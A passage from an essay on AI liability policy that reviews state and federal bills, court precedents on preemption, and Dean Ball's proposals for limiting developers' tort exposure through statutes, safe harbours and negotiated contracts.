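Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Legislators would need to define "taking part" carefully. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that some criminal laws may be hard to apply to AI because they require intent and were designed for human offenders. A 2025 Rhode Island bill tried to solve a similar problem in civil cases, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). If a claim required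 a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had it unless the defendant proved otherwise.

### Overriding state law

An AI Frontiers article argues that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set good rules for AI, and that small companies would struggle to comply with fifty different sets of rules. It calls for Congress to act, because otherwise courts will set the law by default in suits like *Garcia*. That concern is reasonable, but a single federal rule would also apply any mistake nationwide, whereas under state law, people injured in New York could still sue when Mississippi kept the privity requirement.

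In June 2026, Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The expiry date would limit the damage if the ban proved to be a mistake.

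The ban's effect on lawsuits is less clear. Most ordinary claims would probably survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI. A state law based on the Future of Life Institute's bill would be more vulnerable. The ban's exact wording could also decide whether thousands of people can sue. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state boat-safety "laws and regulations" did not block a common-law claim over a propeller without a guard. In 2008, it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices did block common-law claims over a burst catheter.

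Senators have discussed a broader draft bill that would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The duty would last because its requirements can change with each model. But it would not compensate anyone if only the government could enforce it.

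A March 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would combine an override with new rights to sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* says developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The White House prefers less liability. According to The Fulcrum's summary, its policy framework says developers should not be responsible when others misuse their tools. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the Congress elected in November to want stricter AI rules but notes that the president could veto any bill. State courts may therefore be deciding AI cases under existing law for some time.

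### Dean Ball's case against relying on tort law

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the White House, thinks that outcome would be a mistake. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that software has grown quickly partly because developers could disclaim liability in their contracts. He expects judges to start applying tort law to AI whether or not legislators act, and fears that broad liability would halt much of that growth. He writes that judges, juries and scholars built strict product liability largely without legislation, and that only a statute can protect developers from a bad ruling.

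Ball is mostly right about how strict product liability began, but courts can correct bad rulings without a statute. Judges limited *Goodman*, abandoned *Evans*, and brought fault back into most design-defect cases. Ball's concern is stronger if a bad ruling becomes hard to change before another court reconsiders it.

He considers two compromises. Developers could accept a regulator in return for limits on liability, or they could gain protection from lawsuits by following recognised safety standards. California's SB 813 proposed something like the second. Either could give developers more certainty than jury trials, but the protection would be dangerous if the standards fell behind the technology. Judge Hand held the tugs' owners liable for not having radios even though most of the industry had none. They would have escaped liability under a law that protected anyone who followed industry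 practice.

Ball's own draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is friendlier to the common law. One stated aim is to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI. Another is to create a three-year national learning period to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

Ball's most unusual idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each business use of an AI agent. The contract would divide the risks between the developer and its customer, and the developer would receive protection from tort claims. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. He accepts that this would not work for catastrophes, and suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's might cover them.

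The main difficulty, raised in a comment beneath Ball's essay, is that an injured stranger has no contract with the developer. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the two parties would have little reason to be generous. Suppose the delivery firm and the developer agreed to pay outsiders up to $50,000. The wholesaler, which lost $200,000, would have to bear the other $150,000 if the protection from tort claims also applied to claims by outsiders. Legislators could set a higher minimum, as Ball suggests they might for users, but they would have to keep raising it as agents took on work that could cause larger losses.
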